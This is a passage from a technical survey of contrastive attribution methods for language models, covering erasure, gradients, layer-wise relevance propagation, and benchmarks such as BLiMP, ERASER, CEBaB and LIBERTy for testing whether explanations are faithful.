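- Contrastive erasure is d(**x**) − d(**x** without *i*), where "without *i*" means setting **x**ᵢ to zero and running the model again.

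The gradient norm is never negative, so it shows how sensitive the choice is to a word but not which output the word favours. The other two scores can be positive or negative. Each is the word's ordinary score for the fact minus its ordinary score for the foil, so equal effects on the two logits cancel out.

Suppose GPT-2's logits are 9 for "barking", 6 for "crying" and 7 for "walking", and erasing "dog" changes them to 7, 6 and 5. The logit difference between "barking" and "crying" falls from 3 to 1, so the contrastive erasure score of "dog" is 2. The table adds invented results for two other words.

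| Word erased | Logits afterwards (barking, crying, walking) | Score for "barking" alone | Rather than "crying" | Rather than "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 8, 5, 7.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| dog | 7, 6, 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| from | 4, 1, 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The word "from" has by far the highest score for "barking" alone, but erasing it lowers all three logits equally, so it contributes nothing to either contrast.

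Erasure measures the effect of actually removing a word, but it needs a separate run for every word. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the words, but they describe only the effect of very small changes.

### Agreement with grammar rules

Besides a study with human participants, Yin and Neubig ran an automatic test on BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. One pair is "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". Here "themselves" is the fact, "herself" is the foil, and "teenagers" is the word that decides between them. Yin and Neubig wrote rules that find the deciding word for 12 of BLiMP's 67 kinds of pair, although their tables list only 11. Most of these kinds concern agreement, such as between a subject and its verb or between "this" and a noun.

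Each method's scores rank the words before the predicted one, and the method gets 1 divided by the rank of the deciding word, so it gets 1 for ranking that word first and 0.5 for ranking it second. The table gives the averages for GPT-2 and for GPT-Neo, a similar but larger model. Even random scores averaged 0.58 and 0.59, because the sentences are short.

| | GPT-2: fact alone | GPT-2: contrast | GPT-Neo: fact alone | GPT-Neo: contrast |
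|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Contrast raised every average, but only by 0.02 to 0.07. Without contrast, the two gradient methods did no better than chance.

In "Phillip was lifting this mouse", the deciding word, "this", comes directly before the predicted word. On sentences of this kind, gradient times input with GPT-2 scored 0.984 when explaining the fact alone and 0.507 with contrast. When an adjective came between the two words, as in "this upset child", the score for the fact alone fell to 0.345, which is worse than chance, and the contrastive score fell to 0.448. The grammar is the same in both cases, so the 0.984 mostly reflects the method's tendency to mark the last word of the input.

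This test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the rules describe how English works and GPT-2 might use other cues. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, repeated it without two of the sets on verbs, which contained many sentences like "Many people have hidden away". Both "many" and "people" show that the verb should be plural. If a model relies on "many", a faithful explanation will mark it, and the test will count this as a mistake. Sentences like "Many sheep have hidden away", where only "many" shows the number, would help show which cue the model uses.

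Ferrando and colleagues also show a sentence in which GPT-2 chooses between "has" and "have" to agree with "report". None of the three contrastive methods picked out "report". The methods measure somewhat different things, but a user who wants to know which word mattered would get a different answer from each.

The grammar rules are an even weaker guide to which words influenced the model when its prediction is wrong. If GPT-2 gives "herself" a higher probability than "themselves" after "Many teenagers were helping", it may not have used the word "teenagers", and a faithful explanation should then give that word a low score. Yin and Neubig found no clear advantage for contrastive explanations on sentences that GPT-2 got wrong.

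### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Erasure scores do not generally add up to the logit difference. Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the logit difference as a total and divides it among the input words, working backwards from the output one layer at a time. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, set out the rules. In a linear layer, each number zⱼ is a sum of contributions aᵢwᵢⱼ from the numbers aᵢ in the layer below. If zⱼ has relevance Rⱼ, then aᵢ receives

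Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Each number's share is proportional to its contribution. In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

In the earlier example, **h** is (2, 1, 3) and the logit difference between "dentist" and "accountant" is 5. The contrastive direction is (1, 0, 1), so the three numbers in **h** have relevances of 2, 0 and 3. Suppose the third number is the sum of 4 from "Oral" and −1 from "English". "Oral" then receives 4/3 of the relevance of 3, which is 4. "English" receives −1, which means that it shifted the prediction towards "accountant".

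Multiplication is harder to handle. Language models move information between words by attention, in which they compute a weight for each word and multiply it by a vector from that word, and both the weight and the vector depend on the input. One version of the method, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the vectors. A newer version, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between the weights and the vectors. It then passes the weights' half back through a softmax, using a rule that doesn't preserve the total, so its scores add up to the logit difference only approximately.

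*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting relevance equally between multiplied values makes the result depend on how the multiplications are grouped. Suppose a model multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 receives 12 and the other two numbers receive 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 receives 12 and the others 6 each. Few people would regard moving the brackets as a different reason for the output, although faithfulness also concerns the process, so different processes may need different explanations.

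You et al. also found that CP-LRP agreed with erasure more closely than AttnLRP did when BERT classified film reviews. This counts against AttnLRP only if erasure is the right standard. If three numbers multiply to 24, setting any one of them to zero lowers the product by 24, so erasure gives each number a credit of 24, or 72 in total. When an output depends on all of its causes being present, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit among them.

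The main practical advantage of relevance propagation is speed. One backward pass scores every word, while erasing the tokens of a 12,000-token prompt one at a time takes 12,000 runs.

### Explaining real failures

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used AttnLRP to study models' mistakes on widely used benchmarks. The fact was the wrong token the model had written, and the foil was a token that would have led to a correct result. They computed the logit difference between the two and propagated it back to the input. Words with positive scores favoured the wrong token, and those with negative scores favoured the foil.

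| Benchmark | Task | Model | Failures | Usable pairs | Average input length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent with apps and tools | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

Tan and colleagues asked four large language models to identify the first token at which the output went wrong. Human annotators then checked the cases where at least two models agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, two or more models agreed to within three tokens in 87% to 89% of cases, but on the exact token in only 56% to 74%. Exact agreement matters because each set of scores explains the choice of one token.

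To find the alternative, the researchers chose the highest-ranked of the failing model's top ten tokens at that point that led the model to continue correctly when it replaced the wrong token. If none did, they tried the top ten from a larger model in the same family, and if that failed too, they searched by hand. They also required a logit difference above 1, which means that the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the alternative.

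These requirements excluded most failures. The researchers could find no suitable alternative for about two thirds of failures on IFEval and GAIA2, and they could not identify the wrong token in 43% of the coding failures. In the remaining cases, a single different token would have prevented the failure, so these cases are probably easier to explain than most. Their number is also unclear, because the percentages imply about 145 usable failures on IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus combined, but the appendix gives a total of 57.

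In one IFEval prompt, the user asks for a Shakespearean-style travel itinerary for Japan without commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma instead of the alternative, "and". The word "commas" in the instruction did not receive a negative score, so by this measure it did not discourage the comma. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the word's score was clearly negative. In a coding example, a function had to work whichever of two numbers, a and b, was larger. The model wrote "range(a" instead of the correct "range(min", and an earlier "(a" in the prompt had a high positive score.

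On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, Tan and colleagues judged that the word scores alone were enough to identify the cause of most of the usable failures. The most common diagnosis was that relevant words, like "commas", had too little influence. Many failures in mathematics remained unexplained. For example, one model wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then continued with the digit 0 instead of 1. This is an arithmetic mistake, so it is hard to see how scores for the prompt's words could explain it.

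Tracing relevance through the layers helped explain some failures that the word scores did not. In one, the model had to repeat a request and then answer it, starting the answer with double angle brackets. It repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First", the next word of the prompt. The brackets in the prompt strongly favoured the right token, and at layer 16 they had more influence than "First". But "First" gained more influence in later layers. Activation patching could test whether those layers determine the outcome.

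### Whether the diagnoses are faithful

The diagnoses depend on human judgement as well as on the scores. Two annotators initially agreed on whether a failure was explained in only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After they discussed their definitions, they agreed in 88% of the coding cases. A low score for "commas" may correctly show that the word had little influence, but only a reader who knows the task can tell that it should have had more.

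This makes it easy to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Tan and colleagues credit AttnLRP and CP-LRP for marking "not allowed" and "commas" as important in the itinerary example, where an ordinary gradient marks "Japan" and "Shakespearean". But the model broke the instruction, so a faithful explanation need not give it much weight. If "commas" was important and its score was not negative, the score must have been positive, which would mean that mentioning commas made the model more likely to write a comma.

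A masking test gives better evidence that the words AttnLRP picked out helped to produce the mistakes. In 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked the tokens that each method scored highest until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 2.0 with CP-LRP, and both methods succeeded every time. The ordinary gradient took 3.7 tokens and succeeded in 96.7% of cases.

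However, the test counts a switch to any other token as a success, even another wrong one, so it does not test the contrast with the chosen foil. The researchers also report no results for masking random tokens, which would show how easily these predictions change. Masking words that had too much influence also cannot confirm the most common diagnosis, that other words had too little. Rewording the instruction about commas to make it more prominent would test that diagnosis more directly.

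Tan and colleagues also ran larger models on the IFEval failures of Qwen3-0.6B. The 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions corrected most of them. Instruction words had no negative influence overall in the smallest model, but they clearly favoured the right token in the larger ones. Where a larger model still failed, its scores were nearly the same as the smallest model's.

Training had a similar effect on another model, Olmo-3-7B-Think. The researchers took its failures after 1,000 steps of training on example answers and followed them through later versions. The preference for the wrong tokens declined steadily, and the scores changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. A later stage, Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to favour one of two responses, moved the scores further in the same direction. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed them less.

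Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models genuinely improve rather than exploit misleading cues, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The scores add up to roughly the logit difference, so their total must become more negative when a model starts to prefer the right token. The only additional evidence is how the change is distributed across the prompt, such as the shift in the scores of the instruction words. The comparison also uses prompts that the smallest model got wrong, so almost any other competent model would do better.

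### Choosing the foil

A classifier has a short list of possible foils, and BLiMP supplies one for every sentence, but in open-ended text somebody has to choose the foil. Tan and colleagues chose foils that suit a developer who wants to correct a mistake. A traveller reading the itinerary might instead wonder why the model wrote "halls" rather than "temples", and the scores for the comma don't explain that. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes the choice of foil as non-trivial even when people explain things to each other.

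The effect of changing the foil depends on how different the foils are. For each of 12 failures, Tan and colleagues tried three other plausible foils. On average, 7.5 of the ten words that most favoured the wrong token stayed the same. In the "barking" example, by contrast, changing the foil from "crying" to "walking" moved the emphasis from "dog" to "stop".

In another experiment, Yin and Neubig took 80 common words as facts, paired each with 10,000 foils in 500 sentences, and grouped the foils that led to similar explanations of GPT-2's predictions. When the fact was "he", one group consisted of "she", "her" and other female pronouns. When it was "black", one group contained mainly colours and another mainly nationalities and places. Some groups were less coherent, such as one for "five" that consisted mostly of very common words like "the", "to" and "a". Still, the results suggest that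 the kind of foil often matters more than the exact word, so a user who wants to know why the model wrote "black" could start by deciding whether to compare it with another colour or a nationality.

Sometimes no single token marks the error. A summary may leave out an important point, or a calculation may go wrong through several small slips. Tan and colleagues suggest comparing whole phrases or reasoning steps in such cases. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) already explain whole responses in *DELTATRACE*. They measure how much the log-probability of a fixed response drops when they mask the context, then divide the total drop among the masked tokens as their scores. In a test on Qwen3-8B that deletes the highest-ranked words, their method did better than AttnLRP on 12 of 13 tasks.

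This method contrasts two prompts, though, rather than two responses. It explains why the response is more probable with the context than without it, but not why the model gave that response rather than another. Subtracting the scores for a second response would restore the foil. But someone would have to write that response, and the same correction can take many forms, which may differ from the first response in length and wording as well as in the point at issue.

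### Fixing the rest of the question

Even with a foil, the question is incomplete. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that an attribution score has no fixed meaning until five things are clear:

- the quantity to explain, such as a logit, a probability or a logit difference
- what stays fixed during the calculation
- the part of the output to explain
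- the process by which the model generates text
- the words or other features that can receive a score

Naming a foil changes the first of these but does not settle the others. The last matters because a model that generates text takes its own earlier output as input. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words already written help to predict "noir", so they can receive high scores. Finding which English word led to "noir" requires excluding the French words from scoring, and then "black" stands out.

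Nguyen measured the effect on 120 factual questions with the model OLMoE, using Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the total attribution, and the user's question received 25%. A reader could easily conclude that the question hardly mattered, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Holding the model's earlier words fixed and scoring only the prompt also changed the ranking of the prompt's words. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and shared about half of their top five words.

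The choice of quantity had a similar effect. Rankings based on a token's probability and on the logarithm of that probability had a correlation of only 0.47. An ordinary gradient would rank the words identically for both, because one gradient is a positive multiple of the other. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path, and the multiple changes along that path, so the rankings can differ. Two explanations of the same prediction can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

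For the Shakespearean itinerary, a complete question would be which words in the user's request raised the logit of the comma above that of "and", given the seven words the model had already written. If those seven words can also receive scores, "halls" might score highest, because a comma often follows a phrase like "In the land of thy golden halls". That would explain well why a comma fitted there, but not why the instruction failed.

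## Tests of faithfulness with a known answer

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction, and researchers cannot observe a model's reasons directly to see which method is right. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which one attribution method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, two others gave it the lowest, and a fourth gave it a middling score. A developer who suspects that the classifier judges films by the names in them could not tell from these scores whether the review supports the suspicion. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, either by removing the words an explanation names and checking how the output changes, or by setting up a case in which they already know part of the right answer.

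### Erasing the words in a rationale

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven datasets in which people had marked the rationale for each label. Comparing a method's rationale with the human one measures plausibility. To measure faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues run the classifier again on part of the text and record the probability p of the label it first predicted:

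- comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the rationale)
- sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(rationale alone)

Suppose a classifier gives "dentist" a probability of 0.73 for a whole biography, 0.30 for the biography without "Oral", and 0.68 for "Oral" alone. The rationale "Oral" then has a comprehensiveness of 0.43 and a sufficiency of 0.05. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

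The two scores can disagree without either being wrong. In the earlier biography that mentions a degree in dentistry, teeth and a clinic, the degree alone is enough for the model to predict "dentist". But the degree's comprehensiveness is zero, because the teeth and the clinic are also enough, so deleting the degree changes nothing.

Neither score compares the prediction with a foil. Comprehensiveness would therefore give almost no weight to the mention of a medical centre, which barely changes the probability of "dentist" but clearly favours it over "accountant". Replacing the probability with the logit difference between the two words would solve this.

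A more common objection is that a text with words missing is unlike anything the classifier was trained on, so the probability may fall because the text is strange or because an important word is gone. One remedy is to retrain the classifier on texts with words removed, but *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that this tests a different classifier from the one in use. The new classifier may also learn to predict from the remaining words, which makes a faithful explanation of the old one look unfaithful.

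Replacing words seems to work better than deleting them. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compared several ways of removing important words from the input of a Gemma language model. Deleting the words, putting a neutral token in their place or hiding them from the model's attention often produced inputs outside the model's normal range, but having an editor replace them with other words did not.

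Because incomplete texts are unusual, the scores are also easy to manipulate, as *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows. For example, a classifier could treat ordinary texts as before but become unsure whenever it detects a gap. Its comprehensiveness scores would rise, though its explanations would be no better. DeYoung and colleagues themselves say that how best to measure faithfulness is an open question.

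### Planted cues

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting a clue to the label in the data. Jacovi and colleagues tested their contrastive method this way on natural language inference. They added "Indeed," to the start of the second sentence in every pair labeled entailment, and "Though," if the label was contradiction or neutral. The added word separates entailment from the other two labels but doesn't help distinguish contradiction from neutral. A contrastive method should therefore pick out the added word when explaining why the model predicted contradiction rather than entailment, and a different word when explaining why it predicted contradiction rather than neutral.

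They made two more versions of the data, one in which the planted word singled out contradiction and one in which it singled out neutral, and trained a classifier on each. They masked the planted word in 10% of the training data so that masking it later would not produce a kind of text the classifiers had not been trained on. All three classifiers were more than 97% accurate, compared with 90.1% for one trained on the ordinary data, which suggests that all three used the planted word.

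In 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, the method picked out the right kind of word 98.45%, 96.9% and 96.1% of the time for the three classifiers. Some of the misses may not be errors by the method, because a classifier need not use the planted word every time. Jacovi and colleagues then masked the planted word and measured how much the fact's share changed against each foil.

| Label singled out by the planted word | Fact | Change against that label | Change against the third label |
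|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Contradiction | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| Entailment | Neutral | 0.101 | 0.002 |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 0.067 | 0.003 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 0.106 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 0.079 | 0.007 |

The method identified the right foil in all six cases. The changes were small, probably because the classifiers had learned from the masked examples to classify without the planted word.

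This is good evidence that the method responds to the foil and not only to the fact. But the planted word is a very easy cue to find, because it is always in the same place, always determines the answer, and is unrelated to the rest of the sentence. Gender in a biography is spread over many words and correlated with other things a classifier could use.

Bastings and colleagues made the cue harder to find. They added artificial tokens to sentiment and toxicity datasets, which have only two labels, so the foil is always the other label. In the simplest version, one token decides the label. In the second, the token counts only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens decides the label. To make the last two versions more realistic, they also added one of the tokens by itself to some ordinary texts, where it does not predict the label.

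Accuracy tests confirmed that the models used the cues. On test texts where only the cue predicts the label, models trained with the cue were at least 99.7% accurate, and models trained without it were 50% accurate, which is chance. Accuracy on the original test texts fell by at most 0.6 points. These results show that the cue determines the predicted label in the artificial texts, so a faithful attribution method should rank the cue's tokens first.

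Some of the most popular versions of these methods did poorly even on simple cues, while one that other researchers had dismissed as too simplistic did remarkably well for BERT. Details that papers often treat as minor, such as whether to start from the logit or the probability, could change the result considerably. Knowing only that an explanation comes from "integrated gradients" is therefore not enough to judge how far to trust it.

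### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

The CEBaB benchmark tests explanations without planting anything. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that each rewrite changed one aspect and kept everything else the same. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or absent from the review. The originals and rewrites came to 15,089 texts, and five people rated each one from one to five stars.

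In a simplified example, the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" has four stars. Changing the food gives "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", which has two. To measure the effect of the food on a classifier, researchers run the classifier on both reviews and subtract the first review's probabilities from the second's. The numbers below are invented, and the last row shows what an explanation method might estimate from the original review alone.

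| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent lobster | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Terrible lobster | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Measured effect | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Estimated effect | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

Abraham and colleagues calculate the error of an estimate in three ways. The straight-line distance between the true and estimated effects is √(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.32. The cosine distance compares only their directions and is 0.02 here, so the estimate is right about which ratings bad food makes more or less likely. The third measure compares only their sizes, which are 0.81 for the true effect and 0.53 for the estimate, so the method underestimates the effect by 0.28.

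The effects can also be used to answer contrastive questions, such as "why four stars rather than two?" Here, the edit lowered the probability of four stars by 0.6 and raised that of two stars by 0.5. But the benchmark scores all five numbers together, so a method can do well overall and still be wrong about a particular pair of ratings.

Researchers can use CEBaB to distinguish how a classifier behaves from how people would expect it to behave. The next table shows the average change in star rating when an aspect goes from negative to positive, first in people's ratings and then in the predictions of a BERT classifier trained on the reviews.

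| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT reacts more strongly to service than people do. A faithful explanation of BERT therefore has to put the effect of service at about 1.4 stars, even though an effect of one star would seem sensible to a restaurant-goer.

### A simple baseline that was hard to beat

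Abraham and colleagues compared the explanation methods with a simple baseline. To estimate how terrible food would change the classifier's output for the lobster review, the baseline searches for another customer's review with bad food, good decor, bad service and no mention of noise. It then subtracts the output for the lobster review from the output for the other review. The table gives the errors for BERT; lower is better.

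| Method | Distance | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Matching baseline | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Average difference between reviews with each value | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Simple model of the classifier (S-Learner) | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Null-space projection | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Gradient along a concept's direction (TCAV) | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
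| Share of credit for each concept (ConceptSHAP) | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |

No method beat the baseline on size. Null-space projection was the only one to beat it on direction, and it did so narrowly. The S-Learner, which predicts the classifier's output from the four aspects alone, had the smallest distance. TCAV and ConceptSHAP did no better than guessing on the direction of an effect.

The comparison gives some advantage to the baseline and the S-Learner, which use the direction of the aspect's change and predicted labels for all four aspects of the review. Null-space projection, CausaLM, TCAV and ConceptSHAP use neither, so they return the same estimate whether the lobster becomes terrible or disappears from the review. CausaLM and null-space projection can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, so part of their error comes from estimating a somewhat different effect from the one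 tested.

The ranking on CEBaB also differs from an earlier one. On Feder and colleagues' artificial sentences about moods, CausaLM came close to the true effects and null-space projection was far off, but on CEBaB null-space projection has the smaller error in both distance and direction. A single known-answer test is therefore a poor basis for ranking methods in general.

The answers in CEBaB are also imperfectly known. The classifier's reaction to a rewritten review can be observed directly, but the writer decides how strongly the review condemns the food. In 176 cases, two rewrites of the same review had the same goal. Most of these pairs differed by at most one star, which is small compared with the effect of changing the food but as large as the average effect of changing the service.

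### Counterfactuals written by a language model

Having people rewrite texts is expensive, so *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) uses ChatGPT instead. The prompt specifies which aspect to change and which aspects to hold fixed. The explanation is the difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and the rewritten text.

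This is slow and costly if someone needs many explanations, so Gat and colleagues also trained a model to find good matches among existing reviews, which can be up to 1,000 times faster. For training, ChatGPT wrote correct rewrites and deliberately wrong ones, in which a different aspect had changed. The model learned to place a review close to its correct rewrites and far from the wrong ones. After training, it finds matches without ChatGPT.

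They also proposed a minimum requirement for faithfulness, called order-faithfulness. If an explanation method ranks one change above another, the first must really have the larger effect on the model:

S(change 1) > S(change 2) exactly when effect(change 1) > effect(change 2)

Here S is the method's average score. For BERT, the method would have to rank service (1.42) above ambiance (1.27). Scores of 10 for service and 5 for ambiance would be enough, because only the order matters.

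Gat and colleagues prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always meet this requirement, and that any method using only observed data can fail it. To prove the second claim, they add a hidden common cause and choose a new model so that the observed data look the same but the order of the two effects is reversed. A method using only observed data gives the same ranking in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. The first claim assumes that the counterfactuals lead, on average, to the same predictions as real interventions, so it does not cover a language model that makes the same mistake in every rewrite.

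They tested the methods on CEBaB with five models, including two versions of Llama 2. The table gives each method's error, averaged over the three measures, when it uses one counterfactual and when it averages over ten.

| Source of the counterfactual | One | Ten |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on people's rewrites | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, shown no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
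| Trained matching model | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching baseline from CEBaB | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Written counterfactuals had much smaller errors than matched ones. Averaging helped every method, and averaging ten random reviews worked almost as well as using one carefully chosen match, so much of the error in matching comes from accidental differences between two reviews. The trained matching model's error fell to 0.09 when the candidates included people's own rewrites, so its main limitation is that good matches are rare.

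T5 ranked first, but it was trained on CEBaB's own rewrites. The benchmark uses human rewrites as the correct answers, so an editing model scores higher if it writes like the people who wrote them.

### When the benchmark's answers come from a causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced the human writers with an explicit set of equations. They built three datasets: interviews with nurses about violence at work, forum posts describing symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. The equations for each dataset define how at least eight concepts influence one another. GPT-4o then turns a set of values for these concepts into a text of about 300 words or more, following a template and a made-up persona.

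Toker and colleagues produce a counterfactual by changing one concept, recalculating everything that depends on it and having GPT-4o write the text again. They keep the template, persona and random numbers the same, and GPT-4o always takes its most probable next word, so none of the difference between the two texts is due to chance.

Toker and colleagues found the reverse of the ranking from CEBaB. The best method matched texts using a model trained on the same prediction task, and its average error was 0.34. Counterfactuals written by a language model had an error of 0.55, and linear concept erasure had an error of 0.65, though they could test erasure only on symptoms. They also measured how often each method put two effects in the right order. The best method did so 74% of the time, and the counterfactuals written by a language model did so 49% of the time, which is about chance. Gat and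 colleagues' proof evidently does not hold for the rewrites that a language model actually produces.

Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they imitate human editing well. That is plausible, but their own benchmark may favour matching for a similar reason, since the candidate texts come from the same equations and the same writer as the correct answers.

The two benchmarks also define the effect of a concept differently. CEBaB's writers changed one aspect and kept the others the same. In the job applications, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and work experience, because the equations link them. A model that ignored gender could therefore still show an "effect of gender" by reacting to education. GPT-4o's probabilities shifted by a total of 0.21 when gender changed, but this figure does not show how much of the shift was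 a reaction to gender itself, which someone checking a hiring model for discrimination would need to know.

The best method worked well for DeBERTa, a classifier trained on the data (an error of 0.16), but much less well for GPT-4o (0.48). The three concepts that most influenced GPT-4o's judgements of applicants were work experience, education and race, but the method listed age instead of race.

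### Whether measures of faithfulness agree

Researchers can also use known answers to test the measures of faithfulness themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) found that these measures can contradict each other, and introduced diagnosticity to decide which to trust. A measure's diagnosticity is the probability that it gives the higher score to the more faithful of two explanations.

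Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, used this kind of test on explanations in words. They made two versions of a language model with different false beliefs, usually by stating the belief in the prompt. In one example, the first version has the belief that Rihanna is a researcher and the second that she is a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but the explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful only to the first.

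They tested seven measures on four tasks with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. No measure scored reliably above 0.5, the value for guessing. The most consistent one, which checks whether the answer stays the same when the model's reasoning is paraphrased, was significantly above 0.5 in five of eight tests. Another measure replaces the reasoning with dots to see whether the answer changes. On simple factual questions it scored 0.824 with Qwen but 0.280 with Gemma, so with Gemma it usually ranked the wrong explanation higher. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, no measure did significantly better than guessing.

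Some of the lowest scores come simply from how ties are counted. One measure scored 0.000 in every test, but it only outputs "faithful" or "unfaithful", and Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure. A measure that gives both explanations the same verdict every time therefore scores zero without ever rating the wrong one higher. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced yes-or-no verdicts with degrees, the scores rose sharply. The measure that uses dots, for example, went from 0.008 to 0.824 on factual questions with Qwen.

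The known answers were also less certain for analogies about capital cities. If the model has acquired a false belief, the faithful explanation should be more predictable to it than the unfaithful one. This was nearly always true for factual questions, but less than half the time for the analogies. Scores on the analogies therefore provide little evidence about the measures.

Measures of faithfulness often disagree outside such controlled tests too. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two measures to the same explanations, which four language models wrote for answers to common-sense questions. On average, the measures disagreed on 48% of the explanations, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. The rate ranged from 36% for Mistral-7B to 54% for Llama-70B. A finding that most of a model's explanations are faithful may therefore depend mainly on the choice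 of measure.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces such conflicts to three choices: what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ in the comparisons they use, since comprehensiveness removes the rationale and sufficiency removes everything else. CEBaB and LIBERTy differ in what the explanation is taken to claim. The paper applies this analysis to the notices lenders send to explain why they refused someone credit, and finds that this setting justifies some choices but leaves others open.

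If a contrastive explanation gives "oral" as the answer to "why dentist rather than surgeon?", it means that the word raised the logit of "dentist" relative to that of "surgeon". A test of this explanation should measure the effect on the difference between those two logits and ignore the logits of other words, such as "accountant". Of the tests described here, only the one by Jacovi and colleagues, which uses planted words, checks whether an explanation changes correctly with the foil.

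### Models whose reasons nobody planted

Failing a known-answer test is more informative than passing one. If a method cannot find a single token that decides every label, it is unlikely to find a subtle cue spread over a paragraph. Passing shows only that the method can find the kind of cue tested, in a model that researchers trained to use it.

Bastings and colleagues suggest a way to make the test more relevant. A developer starts with a guess about what the model may have learned, such as relying on ratings like "7/10", and plants a similar cue in a copy of the model. The developer then finds out which attribution method detects the planted cue best and uses that method on the original model to help confirm or reject the guess. Even if the method finds nothing, the model may still rely on a kind of cue that the developer never thought to plant.

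CEBaB measures how classifiers react to ordinary changes in a review, so its results do not depend on a planted reason. But they cover only the four aspects that people rewrote. If a classifier also gave higher ratings to longer reviews, no pair in the dataset would isolate that effect. The measured effects, like a flipped label, also do not show how the classifier arrives at its output.

There is little need for an explanation method when someone has already written the right pair of texts, because the measured effect answers the question. The methods are most useful when no such pair exists, but then the benchmarks can only suggest how large the methods' errors might be. The reversal between CEBaB and LIBERTy suggests that even these error estimates may not carry over from restaurant reviews to job applications. For a prediction that matters, it is safer to change what the explanation names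 in that particular text and check whether the fact becomes less likely relative to the foil.

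## How people produce and use contrastive explanations

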